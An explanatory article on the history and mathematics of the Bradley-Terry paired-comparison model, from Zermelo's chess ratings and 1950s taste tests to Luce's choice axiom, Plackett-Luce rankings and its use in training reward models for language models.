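# How the Bradley-Terry model came to train language models

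## The Bradley-Terry model and the problem it solves

The Bradley-Terry model is a formula for the probability that one item beats another in a direct comparison. The items may be chess players, wines or written answers. Each has a positive number, its strength, and its chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Statisticians mostly use the formula in reverse, starting from a record of who beat whom and working out the strengths that best account for it. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, although the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used it for chess in 1928. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) mentions applications to journal citations, animal behaviour, university rankings and the choice of fonts. Developers of language models use it to turn human opinions into a training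 signal.

### Comparing and scoring

People can often say which of two things is better even when they would struggle to score either one. But these comparisons are not much use by themselves, because a ranking has to place every item on one scale, including items that nobody compared with each other. A program that learns by trial and error also needs a score for each attempt.

A simpler method is to ask people for the numbers directly. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested how well that works in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, with 100 people for each task. Some workers gave a number, such as the age of a person in a photograph or the distance between two cities. Others saw the same questions in pairs and picked the one with the larger answer. To count errors the same way for both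 groups, the researchers converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger.

Comparing produced fewer errors than giving numbers on all seven tasks. For distances between cities, workers who compared were wrong 17% of the time, against 46% for those who gave numbers. For the areas of circles, the error rates were 6% and 18%. The gap was small for advertising taglines (29% against 31%), which have no true answer, so the researchers counted disagreement between workers as error. Comparing was also faster. The median worker took 144 seconds to compare paragraphs by their number of spelling mistakes and 525 seconds to count the mistakes. Shah and colleagues concluded that people do not compare two things by first estimating a number for each. If they did, the two groups should have made about the same errors.

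Scores also have a calibration problem, since one judge's 7 may be another judge's 5, and the same judge may drift over an afternoon. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes an image-quality study whose researchers had to run eight extra experiments to bring the scores from seven sessions onto one scale. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that people judging short clips of simulated robots gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Comparison has a further advantage for written answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct response, and that choosing between two responses takes far less effort than writing an ideal one.

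Still, comparisons are not always better than scores. One comparison yields a single bit of information, while a rating from 0 to 100 can yield several. Shah and colleagues analyzed this trade-off mathematically and found that comparisons give better final estimates only when they are sufficiently less noisy than scores. They advised trying both methods on a few questions with known answers before choosing.

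### The formula in its two forms

Write s_i for the strength of item i. The Bradley-Terry model is then

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

If three items, A, B and C, have strengths 4, 2 and 1, then A beats B with probability 4/(4 + 2), or 2/3. B beats C with probability 2/(2 + 1), also 2/3. A beats C with probability 4/(4 + 1), or 4/5.

The second form replaces each strength with its natural logarithm, the item's score. If u_i is the score of item i, then s_i = e^(u_i), and the formula becomes

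P(i beats j) = e^(u_i) / (e^(u_i) + e^(u_j))

Now divide the top and the bottom by e^(u_i). The top becomes 1, and the bottom becomes 1 + e^(u_j − u_i), which gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_i − u_j)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), with x equal to the difference between the two scores. Its graph is an S-shaped curve that passes through 1/2 when the difference is zero and flattens towards 0 on one side and 1 on the other. In the example, the scores are 1.386 for A, 0.693 for B and 0 for C. A leads C by 1.386, and e^(−1.386) is 1/4, so the function gives 1/(1 + 1/4) = 4/5, as before.

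So the two forms are the same model, and we can use whichever is more convenient. Strengths are easier to read, but scores are easier to compute with. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, this is because a score can take any value, positive or negative, while a strength must stay above zero. The difference will matter when a neural network produces the scores.

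The Bradley-Terry model assumes that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. Odds are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, and in this model they equal the ratio of the strengths. The odds are 2 to 1 for A against B and 2 to 1 for B against C, so they are 4 to 1 for A against C. Hamilton and colleagues trace this property to a 1955 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, who took it as his starting point. If odds multiply in this way and each item has a single strength, the Bradley-Terry model follows. An equivalent condition is that a circle of wins is equally likely in either direction. The probability that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5, or 4/45. The probability of the opposite circle, in which A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, is 4/5 × 1/3 × 1/3, also 4/45.

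The assumption that each item has a single strength is a strong one, and most of the model's usefulness comes from it. A hundred items form 4,950 pairs, and without a model each pair would need its own probability. The Bradley-Terry model needs only 99 free numbers. It can therefore predict the result of A against C from games that each played against B. That prediction can be wrong if C has a particular advantage against A, and no set of strengths can reproduce a game like rock-paper-scissors.

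### Only differences between scores matter

The count is 99 rather than 100 because one score can be set to any value. Adding 10 to the scores of A, B and C leaves every difference between them, and therefore every probability, unchanged. Adding a constant to every score multiplies every strength by a constant, so strengths of 4, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as 40, 20 and 10.

Getting definite numbers therefore requires fixing the free constant by convention. Bradley and Terry made the strengths add up to 1, so those in the example become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Fang and colleagues list two other common conventions, making the scores add up to zero or setting one chosen item's score to zero. The same freedom exists in machine learning, where Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to an average of zero because the comparisons didn't determine the rewards' overall level.

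Because of the free constant, a score only compares a wine with the others. B's score of 0.693 places it between A and C and gives its distance from each, but all three wines could still be undrinkable. Similarly, Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that the preferred answer from a language model is often not correct, only better than the alternative.

### Fitting the scores to a record of comparisons

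Nobody knows the strengths in advance, so they have to be estimated. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the strengths that make the observed comparisons most probable. Suppose A and B play three games and A wins two. If A wins each game with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of those results in the order they occurred is p × p × (1 − p). This is 0.125 when p = 1/2, 0.128 when p = 4/5, and 0.148 when p = 2/3, which is the maximum. The estimate is therefore that A is twice as strong as B.

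With more items the principle is the same, but a computer has to find the strengths by repeated approximation. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, works through a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons. The fitted strengths of versions 1 to 4 are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. Tasters never compared versions 3 and 4 with each other, but these strengths imply that version 3 would win about 62% of the time. The model fits the pairs that tasters did compare closely. For example, version 2 beat version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, and the fitted strengths imply about 116. A statistical test also gave no reason to doubt the model. Bradley reported that the model usually fitted his data from food technology and consumer testing well. When it didn't, he often found that tasters were reacting to a characteristic that only one of the products had.

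Maximum likelihood can also fail to give a finite estimate. If A had won all three games, the likelihood would keep rising as A's strength grew, so no finite strength would be best. Hamilton and colleagues give the condition that prevents this: however one divides the items into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other.

Multiplying thousands of probabilities produces extremely small numbers, so programs work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Putting a minus sign in front turns the search for the highest probability into a search for the lowest cost. That cost is the pairwise loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed winner, summed over all comparisons. For one comparison it is

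loss = −ln P(winner beats loser) = ln(1 + e^(−(u_winner − u_loser)))

Both versions appear in the literature on language models, as Lambert notes, and many programs divide the sum by the number of comparisons, which does not change the best scores. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, single results cost the following:

| Result | Probability under the model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 2/3 | 0.405 |
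| B beats A | 1/3 | 1.099 |
| A beats C | 4/5 | 0.223 |
| C beats A | 1/5 | 1.609 |

The loss is larger for an upset than for an expected result. For the three games between A and B, it totals 0.405 + 0.405 + 1.099, or about 1.91, whereas equal strengths would have given 2.08. Computers usually minimise the loss in small steps, whose size depends on its slope. As the winner's score rises, the loss falls at a rate equal to the probability that the model had given to the other outcome. That rate is 1/3 when A beats B and 2/3 when B beats A, so a win for B moves the scores twice as far as a win for A.

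### Later use and origins

The same loss now helps to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model begins as a program that predicts the next piece of text, and developers first train it further on answers written by people so that it responds to requests. Next, people mark which of several answers to the same request they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second neural network, the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and produces one number, the reward. They adjust this network to minimise the pairwise loss, with rewards in place of scores. The network can score answers that nobody has compared because it computes the reward from the text itself, whereas a chess player's score comes from that player's own games. In the last step, the language model is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability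 to each possible answer. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-reward answers more probable. A KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, makes the policy less likely to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used these steps to build InstructGPT. RLHF is now only one part of how developers train a model after its first phase, but Lambert still describes the Bradley-Terry kind of reward model as the most common.

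The two statisticians who gave the Bradley-Terry model its name were working on food. Bradley wrote *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation* at the Virginia Agricultural Experiment Station, and an example in the 1952 paper has two judges comparing roast pork from pigs on different diets. Taste has no natural unit of measurement. Thirty years later, Bradley explained that judging is easier when people are given only a few samples at a time, which limits sensory fatigue. He named food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the main fields of use. Chess and sport are the easiest illustrations of the formula, and Christiano and colleagues explained their own use of it by analogy with chess ratings.

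## Chess in 1928 and food tasting in 1952: the model is found twice

The Bradley-Terry model and its main rival, the Thurstone model, both date from the late 1920s. Louis Thurstone, an American psychologist, developed his model while studying how people compare sensations. Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician, developed what is now called the Bradley-Terry model because he wanted a fair way to score chess tournaments. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, a commentary on Zermelo's paper, the subject then received little attention for about 25 years, until statisticians returned to it in the early 1950s.

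### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Suppose a taster compares two samples of jam. In the theory Thurstone published in 1927, each sample causes a sensation that falls somewhere on an inner scale. The sensation differs slightly each time the sample is tasted, following a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on the sample's average. The taster reports which sensation was higher. The better sample usually wins, but it loses when chance puts its sensation below the other one.

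In the simplest version, known as Case V, the sensations of every sample vary by the same amount, and any correlation between two sensations is the same for every pair. With a suitable unit of measurement, the rule is then

P(i beats j) = Φ(m_i − m_j)

where m is a sample's average sensation and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model written with scores, except that Φ replaces the logistic function.

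The two curves are hard to tell apart except in extreme mismatches. If A beats B two-thirds of the time and B beats C two-thirds of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A beats C 80.0% of the time, and the Thurstone model predicts 80.6%. If two items are ten such steps apart, the weaker one wins 1 time in 1,025 under the Bradley-Terry model and about 1 time in 120,000 under the Thurstone model.

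### Zermelo's method for chess tournaments

Tournament organisers in the 1920s ranked players by games won, counting a draw as half a win. Zermelo accepted this method when all players met each other equally often. But he opens his paper, published in English as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001), by objecting that the method "fails completely for broken-off tournaments", in which some players have played more games than others.

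For example, A and B play 15 games, and A wins 10. A then leaves, and B plays 15 games against C and wins 10. B now has 15 wins and A has 10, so B ranks first by total wins even though A beat B twice as often as B beat A.

Zermelo gave each player a playing strength, used the Bradley-Terry formula for the chance of winning, and chose the strengths by maximum likelihood. In the example, strengths of 4, 2 and 1 match the results exactly, and A is first.

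Glickman points out that Zermelo asserted the formula without argument. The statistician R. A. Fisher had developed maximum likelihood in papers between 1912 and 1925, but it is unclear whether Zermelo knew those papers. Glickman thinks the idea may instead have come from statistical mechanics, a branch of physics that Zermelo knew well.

### Fitting the strengths step by step

The best strengths have a simple property: each player's expected number of wins equals the number that the player really won. For player i this means

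wins of i = sum over opponents j of (games between i and j) × s_i / (s_i + s_j)

The unknown strengths appear inside the sum, so there is generally no direct solution. Zermelo's way round this was to move s_i out of the sum and divide:

new s_i = (wins of i) / (sum over j of (games between i and j) / (s_i + s_j))

One puts a first guess at the strengths into the right-hand side, gets a better set, and repeats with each new set until the numbers stop changing.

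Suppose A, B and C play 15 games per pair. A beats B 10–5, B beats C 10–5, and A beats C 12–3, so A has 22 wins, B has 15 and C has 8. Everyone starts with a strength of 1. Each pair of strengths then adds to 2, so the bottom of the fraction is 15/2 + 15/2 = 15 for every player. The new strengths are 22/15 = 1.47 for A, 15/15 = 1.00 for B and 8/15 = 0.53 for C. In the next round, A's strength becomes 22 / (15/2.47 + 15/2.00) = 1.62, while B's falls to 0.95 and C's to 0.46. Only the ratios matter, so the table shows each round's strengths rescaled to give C a strength of 1.

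| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.75 | 1.88 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.04 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.76 | 2.03 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 2.01 | 1 |
| Limit | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1 |

After the second round, each round roughly halves A's distance from 4. The strengths stop changing at 4, 2 and 1, since A's new strength is then 22 / (15/6 + 15/5) = 22/5.5 = 4.

This was the standard way to fit the model for most of the following century, although it can be slow on larger problems. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the same equation to get a rule that reaches the same answer, in some cases over a hundred times faster. In the example, two rounds of Newman's rule bring A's strength to 4.06 times C's, compared with 3.50 times for Zermelo's. Newman's rule updates one player at a time and uses each new strength immediately. Han,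 Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, showed that it can fail to converge if it updates all the players at once.

### Balanced tournaments and New York 1924

Zermelo also proved that in a balanced tournament, where every pair meets equally often, the fitted strengths put the players in the same order as their total wins. If A is stronger than B, then A has a better chance than B against every other opponent, and a better than even chance against B. With equal schedules, A therefore has more expected wins than B, and also more actual wins, because the fitted strengths make each player's expected and actual wins equal. According to Glickman, Bühlmann and Huber proved in 1963 that among models that depend only on the difference between two scores, Zermelo's is the only one in which the two orders always agree.

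The theorem made the method easier to accept, because the method never overturns the usual ranking in a balanced tournament, where that ranking already worked. For the same reason, a balanced tournament can't show what the method is good for. Zermelo's own worked example was balanced. It was the New York tournament of 1924, for which Time listed eleven players. Emanuel Lasker, the former world champion, won it with 13 wins, six draws and one loss, according to TheArticle's *New York 1924*. That is 20 games, or two against each of ten opponents. Lasker had 16 points, José Raúl Capablanca 14½ and Alexander Alekhine 12, so their order was already clear. The fit added only the distances between them, on a scale where all the strengths summed to 100.

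The formula doesn't allow for draws, which are common in chess, so Zermelo counted each one as half a win for each player. Glickman notes that this amounts to counting every decisive game twice and every draw as one win and one loss. The estimated strengths are the same, but treating the doubled games as real ones makes the estimates seem more certain than they are. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*, a short note from 2000, compared Zermelo's results with those of a later model that predicts draws explicitly, and found little difference.

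### When no finite answer exists

If a fourth player, D, joins the tournament and loses every game, the best value for D's strength is zero, which the formula allows only as a limit.

Zermelo handled such cases by splitting the tournament into what he called prime tournaments. Within each one, the results link every player to every other. Any outsider has beaten every member they played, lost to every member they played, or played none of them. Here A, B and C form one prime tournament, and D forms another alone. Zermelo showed that one can fit the model to each group separately. If the groups have a clear order, the ratio of a lower-group player's strength to a higher-group player's shrinks towards zero. The order isn't always clear. If two groups never played each other and both lost to everyone else, we can't tell from the results which is better.

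Lester Ford worked on the same problem in 1957, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's paper or of Bradley and Terry's. He considered only tournaments that form a single prime group, and clearly stated the condition for a finite answer: for every way of dividing the players into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other.

To see why, suppose nobody in the lower group has beaten anyone in the upper group. Doubling every strength in the upper group leaves the probabilities within each group unchanged and makes the upper group's wins over the lower group more probable. Every further doubling does the same. In Newman's version of the condition, a chain of wins must lead from every player to every other. In the worked case, a chain would lead from C to A even without C's three wins over A, because C beat B and B beat A.

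According to Han and colleagues, Ford proved that a finite and unique set of best strengths exists if and only if the condition is met, and that Zermelo's step-by-step procedure then finds it from any starting point.

Small experiments often break the condition, and researchers have several ways to handle this. Butler's *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model and its extensions* describes a procedure for analysing the results even when some fitted probabilities are 0 or 1. Newman instead adds a mild assumption about the players before looking at any games. This has the same effect as giving each player one win and one loss against an imaginary average opponent, which keeps every strength finite.

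### Food tasting and the "rubber yardstick"

The second discovery grew out of American agricultural research. In January 1950 the US Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Human Nutrition and Home Economics held a three-day conference on how laboratories should measure food quality by tasting. Dawson and Harris (1951) reported the proceedings and reviewed some 300 publications in *Sensory Methods for Measuring Differences in Food Quality*. Laboratories had scored milk from 0 to 3, from 0 to 4 and from 0 to 25. For eggs, some used a five-point scale on which 5 was best, and others used one on which 1 was best. Laboratories often couldn't check their results against one another's. When they added up points for separate qualities, a food made inedible by a single fault could still earn a fairly high total.

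The Research and Marketing Act of 1946 paid for part of that work. It also funded a contract between the Bureau of Agricultural Economics and the Virginia Polytechnic Institute, which Ralph Bradley joined in 1950. Bradley and Milton Terry wrote reports on statistical methods for taste testing under the contract in 1951 and 1952.

Bradley set out the case against numerical scales in a talk in September 1952, published the following March. He wrote that tasters differ in their average scores, and that some use the whole scale while others use only a small part of it. Fixed standards help, but laboratories too often supplied only one. Bradley quoted the food researchers Harrison and Elder, who had called the numerical scale a "rubber yardstick". They had repeatedly seen a wide gap between two samples' scores shrink when they added a third, better sample.

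Statistical methods for analysing scores also relied on assumptions that tasting tends to break. For example, they assumed that scores were independent and equally variable, but tasters get tired. Bradley accepted the usual objection that a ranking throws away the size of a difference, but he argued that when differences are small and hard to detect, a scale can suggest more precision than the judgments have. Tasters who were served two samples at a time also had to stay consistent only long enough to compare them.

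### The formula of 1952 and the roast pork

Bradley later described the formula as a "heuristic extension" of the case with two samples. In that case, the probabilities of choosing each sample, π₁ and π₂, add up to 1 and can serve as measures of worth. For more than two samples, Bradley and Terry kept one such number for each, still adding up to 1, and assumed that the chance of choosing one sample over another was its number divided by the sum of the pair's numbers. Like Zermelo, they began with a convenient formula and did not derive it from a theory of how people choose.

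Bradley and Terry fitted the model by the same step-by-step procedure Zermelo had used. They also published tables of the fitted strengths for small balanced experiments, because few food laboratories had a computer. To use the tables, a laboratory only had to count how often tasters had preferred each sample.

In the 1952 paper's example, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three different diets. Each judge compared every pair of diets five times, making 15 choices in all.

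| Diet | Judge 1: wins | Judge 1: strength | Judge 2: wins | Judge 2: strength | Both: wins | Both: strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.053 | 7 | 0.532 | 8 | 0.248 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.474 | 5 | 0.299 | 12 | 0.427 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.474 | 3 | 0.168 | 10 | 0.325 |

The judges' combined results show almost no difference between the diets. If all three tasted equally good, differences at least this large would turn up more than half the time. But the judges clearly disagreed. The first almost never chose diet 1, and the second chose it most often. If both had the same preferences, a disagreement this strong would arise only about 1.4% of the time, though that figure is approximate because there were so few choices. So the strengths estimated from the combined results are averages that match neither judge's preferences. Bradley and Terry could detect the disagreement because their method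 allowed separate strengths for each judge.

### The link to Thurstone

By 1953 food researchers had two methods of analysing paired comparisons, and Bradley wrote that there was some misunderstanding about how they were related. He explained the connection in his taste-testing paper and thanked R. A. Fisher for "a suggestion on this point".

In Thurstone's model, the difference between two sensations follows a normal curve. Bradley replaced that curve with another symmetrical, bell-shaped one, whose height at x is the slope of the logistic function at x. The area under this curve to the left of x is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that one sample beats another. The logarithm of a sample's strength takes the place of Thurstone's average sensation.

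The two models could therefore share a psychological interpretation, but Bradley added that the formula can hold even if tasters have no inner scale of this kind. In a later paper, *Another Interpretation of a Model for Paired Comparisons*, he derived the same model from several different assumptions about how people choose, and thought some of them described the process better than others.

### Testing the model on tasters' choices

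In 1954 Bradley proposed checking the model by comparing it with a looser one that gives every pair its own probability. The looser model always fits at least as well because it has more free numbers, so the test checks whether it fits better by more than chance would explain. Bradley later applied it to results from the taste test of four product versions. The looser model fitted them slightly better, but if the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 36% of the time.

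A result like that suggests that the model is not badly wrong, but a test on a few dozen comparisons can miss a large error. In the worked case, A beat B 10–5 and B beat C 10–5. If C had beaten A 8–7, the results would run in a circle, which no set of strengths can reproduce. Yet the test statistic would be only about 2.7, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Bradley's report that the model usually fitted his data is therefore stronger evidence than any single test, because a common and serious fault should show up more than once.

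The test also could not show whether the logistic function was a better choice than the normal curve, because both usually pass with so few comparisons. Bradley cites a comparison of the two models on typewriter carbon papers, published in 1958, in which the results were very similar. He preferred his own partly because statisticians had extended it in more ways. Even if the data fit the model, the tasters may not resemble the people who will buy the food.

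### Who cited whom, and how the model got its name

Bradley's 1953 paper lists twelve works on paired comparisons in its bibliography. Two are by Thurstone and three are by Frederick Mosteller, who had recently developed Thurstone's method, but none are by Zermelo. Glickman found that the other leading researchers of the 1950s did not cite Zermelo either, nor did Arpad Elo, whose chess ratings use the same model. Glickman calls today's tournament players indirect inheritors of Zermelo's work, but there is no documented link between the 1928 paper and Elo's ratings beyond the formula they share.

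The earliest citation of Zermelo's paper that Glickman could find is from 1955, when I. J. Good noted only that his own model shared a property with Zermelo's. David and Edwards (2001), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, credit John Moon and Leo Moser, two mathematicians at the University of Alberta, with bringing the paper to statisticians' attention in the mid-1960s. By 1982 Bradley was writing that Zermelo seemed to have proposed the model first. Many later works date Zermelo's paper, *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, to 1929, as does the publisher's record.

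In 1953 Bradley observed that if tasters always prefer one sample, the model assigns it all the strength and hides the differences among the rest, but that one can still rank the rest by analysing them separately. He wrote that this point had "not heretofore been exhibited". Zermelo had covered it, along with more complicated cases, in his treatment of prime tournaments 25 years earlier, but the statisticians had missed this.

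We can only guess why the paper had so little influence. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* attributes this to the laborious calculations and to Zermelo's failure to explain what the strengths mean. He did not stress that the ratio of two strengths gives the odds, or that their logarithms form an evenly spaced scale. Bradley and Terry did recommend using the logarithms. The calculations are a weaker explanation, since Bradley and Terry's were the same, although their tables spared readers the work. It probably also mattered that Zermelo wrote in German about chess, while Bradley and Terry wrote in English for researchers who had experiments to analyse.

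Hamilton and colleagues trace the model's usual name to the 1952 paper. The name was in use by 1967, when a paper in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* offered "a generalization of the Bradley-Terry model" to allow for ties. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) cites that paper and a similar one from 1970. Statisticians were therefore settling on the name at about the time they were learning of Zermelo's claim to the model. Some writers say "Bradley-Terry-Luce", after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who derived the formula from a general axiom about choice in 1959. In 2007 Zermelo's biographers proposed "Zermelo-Bradley-Terry", but the shorter name remains in use, even among authors who credit Zermelo with the model.

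## From pairs to full rankings: Luce, McFadden and Plackett, 1959 to 1975

Zermelo, Bradley and Terry all started from the formula because it was convenient. Between 1959 and 1975, psychologists and economists worked out which assumptions about choosing lead to it. In the same years, the model was extended from pairs to sets of options of any size, and then to full rankings.

### Luce's choice axiom

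The psychologist R. Duncan Luce stated his choice axiom in a 1959 book, *Individual Choice Behavior*. It concerns what happens to people's choices when a menu gets shorter. Suppose a café sells three cakes, and customers choose A with probability 4/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 1/7. One day C sells out. Under the axiom, the other two probabilities keep their proportions and grow until they add up to 1. A's becomes 4/7 divided by 6/7, or 2/3, and B's becomes 1/3. In general, if T is the full menu and S is any part of it,

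P(i from S) = P(i from T) / (sum of P(k from T) over every k in S)

According to *Choosing to Rank* (2018), the axiom also requires that people who never choose an option from one menu never choose it from a larger menu either.

Strengths follow almost immediately. Hamilton and colleagues let s_i be the probability of choosing i from the full menu, multiplied by any positive constant. The constant cancels, and the axiom becomes

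P(i from S) = s_i / (sum of s_k over every k in S)

When S contains only i and j, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Conversely, any set of positive strengths produces choices that obey the axiom.

The odds for A against B are still the ratio of their strengths, 2 to 1, whether or not C is also an option. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Luce defended the axiom by arguing that people often choose in stages, first narrowing the options and then picking from what is left. For a simple decision, he thought, the shortlist shouldn't affect the final probabilities. A customer who narrows the cakes to A and B (probability 6/7) and then picks A (2/3) ends up with A 4/7 of the time. If the customer instead narrows them to A and C, the probability of ending up with A is 5/7 × 4/5, which is also 4/7. Luce accepted that in complicated decisions the outcome probably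 depends on how people group the options.

Another psychologist, Roger Shepard, had used a rule of the same form in 1957 to describe how people confuse similar stimuli. Under his rule, the probability that someone mistakes one tone for another is the similarity between the two, divided by the sum of the similarities between the tone played and every tone that could have been played. These similarities depend on which tone was played, whereas Luce gave each option one fixed strength. Machine-learning researchers later cited the two rules together as the Luce-Shepard choice rule.

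Checking the axiom in full takes a lot of data. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* points out that Luce's result assumes choice data from every possible menu. With ten options, there are 1,013 menus of two or more, far more than most experiments can cover.

### A fixed score plus random noise

The axiom restricts people's choices without describing how they make them. Thurstone had started with that process, which he described as a comparison of sensations that vary from moment to moment. In general terms, random noise is added to each option's score, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. Thurstone assumed that the noise was normally distributed.

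Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, describes how the two approaches came together. Bradley had already shown that a chooser in Thurstone's model follows the Bradley-Terry formula if the difference between the two options' noise has a logistic distribution, and in 1957 Adams and Messick proved that no other distribution of the difference gives that formula. Luce left open which noise distributions produce logistic differences, and whether any noise distribution also reproduces the axiom for choices among more than two options.

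The psychologists Eric Holman and Anthony Marley found one that does both, and Luce and Patrick Suppes reported their result in 1965. It is extreme-value noise, for which

P(noise is at most x) = e^(−e^(−x))

This distribution often describes the largest of many random quantities, much as the normal curve often describes their sum. It is lopsided, with large positive values more common than large negative ones.

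A race between timers shows why it works. Give each option a timer that rings after a random delay, and let its strength be the rate at which it tends to ring. At any moment before the first ring, A's timer is four times as likely as C's to ring next and twice as likely as B's, so A rings first with probability 4/7. The delay of option i equals E_i / s_i, where E_i is a standard random delay that exceeds t with probability e^(−t). Taking minus the logarithm gives

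−ln(E_i / s_i) = u_i + (−ln E_i)

The option with the shortest delay is now the one with the largest total of score plus noise. The noise is at most x when E_i is at least e^(−x), which has probability e^(−e^(−x)), as required. *Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Kim, 2023) gives a short proof of the timer version. Hamilton and colleagues note that in 1967 the statisticians Thompson and Singh also derived the Bradley-Terry model from extreme-value distributions.

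Yellott then showed that some other noise distributions give exactly the same predictions for pairs, so paired comparisons alone can't establish that the noise is extreme-value, however many are collected. He also showed that once people choose among three options as well, only extreme-value noise agrees with the axiom.

Yellott also found that a milder assumption leads to the same conclusion. If someone choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk were instead offered ten identical servings of each, the chance of their choosing coffee should presumably stay the same. When every serving has its own independent noise, only extreme-value noise guarantees this. With normal noise, adding more servings of every drink would gradually make the best-liked drink more likely to be chosen.

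For choosers of this kind, the axiom and the noise assumption are equivalent, so they amount to one argument for the formula, and evidence against either is evidence against the other. Both prove that people will follow the formula if they choose in a certain way, but only data on choices can show whether people do choose that way.

### McFadden's conditional logit

Jacob Marschak and H. D. Block brought the work of Thurstone and Luce into economics in 1960, according to Daniel McFadden's survey *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976). McFadden, an economist at Berkeley, turned that work into a practical method in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). His survey credits Luce for the formula and Marley for the simple proof that derives it from noise.

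Bradley and Terry had estimated a separate strength for every item. In conditional logit, the score is a weighted sum of the option's measurable features, such as its price and travel time, and the researcher estimates the weights. Suppose every extra ten minutes of travel halves a route's strength. Three routes taking 20, 30 and 40 minutes then have strengths in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. The model can also make predictions for a planned route that nobody has used yet. If that route would take 10 minutes, its strength is 8, and the model predicts that 8/15 of travellers would choose it over the other three.

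In Thurstone's theory, the noise comes from variation in one person's sensations. McFadden pointed out that the mathematics is the same if each person has fixed tastes and the noise comes from differences between the people sampled. If travellers choose A over B two-thirds of the time, each of them may choose A two-thirds of the time, or two-thirds of them may always choose A. Economists liked the second interpretation because it let them keep their assumption that each consumer consistently picks what he or she likes best.

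McFadden also proved, independently of Yellott's later paper, that independent noise with the same distribution for every option must follow an extreme-value distribution to produce Luce's formula. The survey calls this distribution "Weibull", Yellott calls it "double exponential", and Fang and colleagues call it "Gumbel", which makes the literature harder to follow.

McFadden shared the 2000 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Daniel L. McFadden* gives forecasts of public transport use as an example of his work. Conditional logit is now part of how machine-learning students learn the Bradley-Terry model. In his Stanford lecture slides, *Human Preference Models*, Koyejo presents the model as a choice between two options with extreme-value noise and notes that "utility" in choice models corresponds to "reward" in reinforcement learning. The slides mistakenly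 give Luce's 1959 book the title of McFadden's paper.

### The Plackett-Luce model

A ranking can be treated as a series of choices. The judge picks a favourite from the full menu, then a favourite from the rest, and continues until one item is left. If every pick follows Luce's formula, the probability of the order 1, 2, ..., n is

s_1 / (s_1 + s_2 + ... + s_n) × s_2 / (s_2 + ... + s_n) × ... × s_(n−1) / (s_(n−1) + s_n)

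This is the Plackett-Luce model. If A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, A comes first with probability 4/7. B then beats C with probability 2/3, so the order A, B, C has probability 4/7 × 2/3, or about 0.38. If the judge names only the first few places, we multiply only the probabilities for those places. The timers produce the same model, because the order in which they ring is the ranking.

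Chatterjee and colleagues note that the ranking of any subset of the items also follows the model, with the same strengths. So A ranks above B with probability 2/3, as in the Bradley-Terry model, no matter how many other items the judge ranks.

Other ways of extending the Bradley-Terry model to rankings give different answers. A judge might work upwards from the bottom, picking the worst item each time with probability proportional to 1 divided by its strength. Or the judge might compare every pair separately and start again whenever the results run in a circle. Dansie (1988), in *The Analysis of Permutations*, a thesis on ranking models, attributes a formula of that second kind to Pendergrass and Bradley. With the same strengths, the three methods give these probabilities:

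| Order | Best first (Plackett-Luce) | Worst first | All pairs, no circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.432 |
| A, C, B | 0.190 | 0.229 | 0.216 |
| B, A, C | 0.229 | 0.190 | 0.216 |
| B, C, A | 0.057 | 0.095 | 0.054 |
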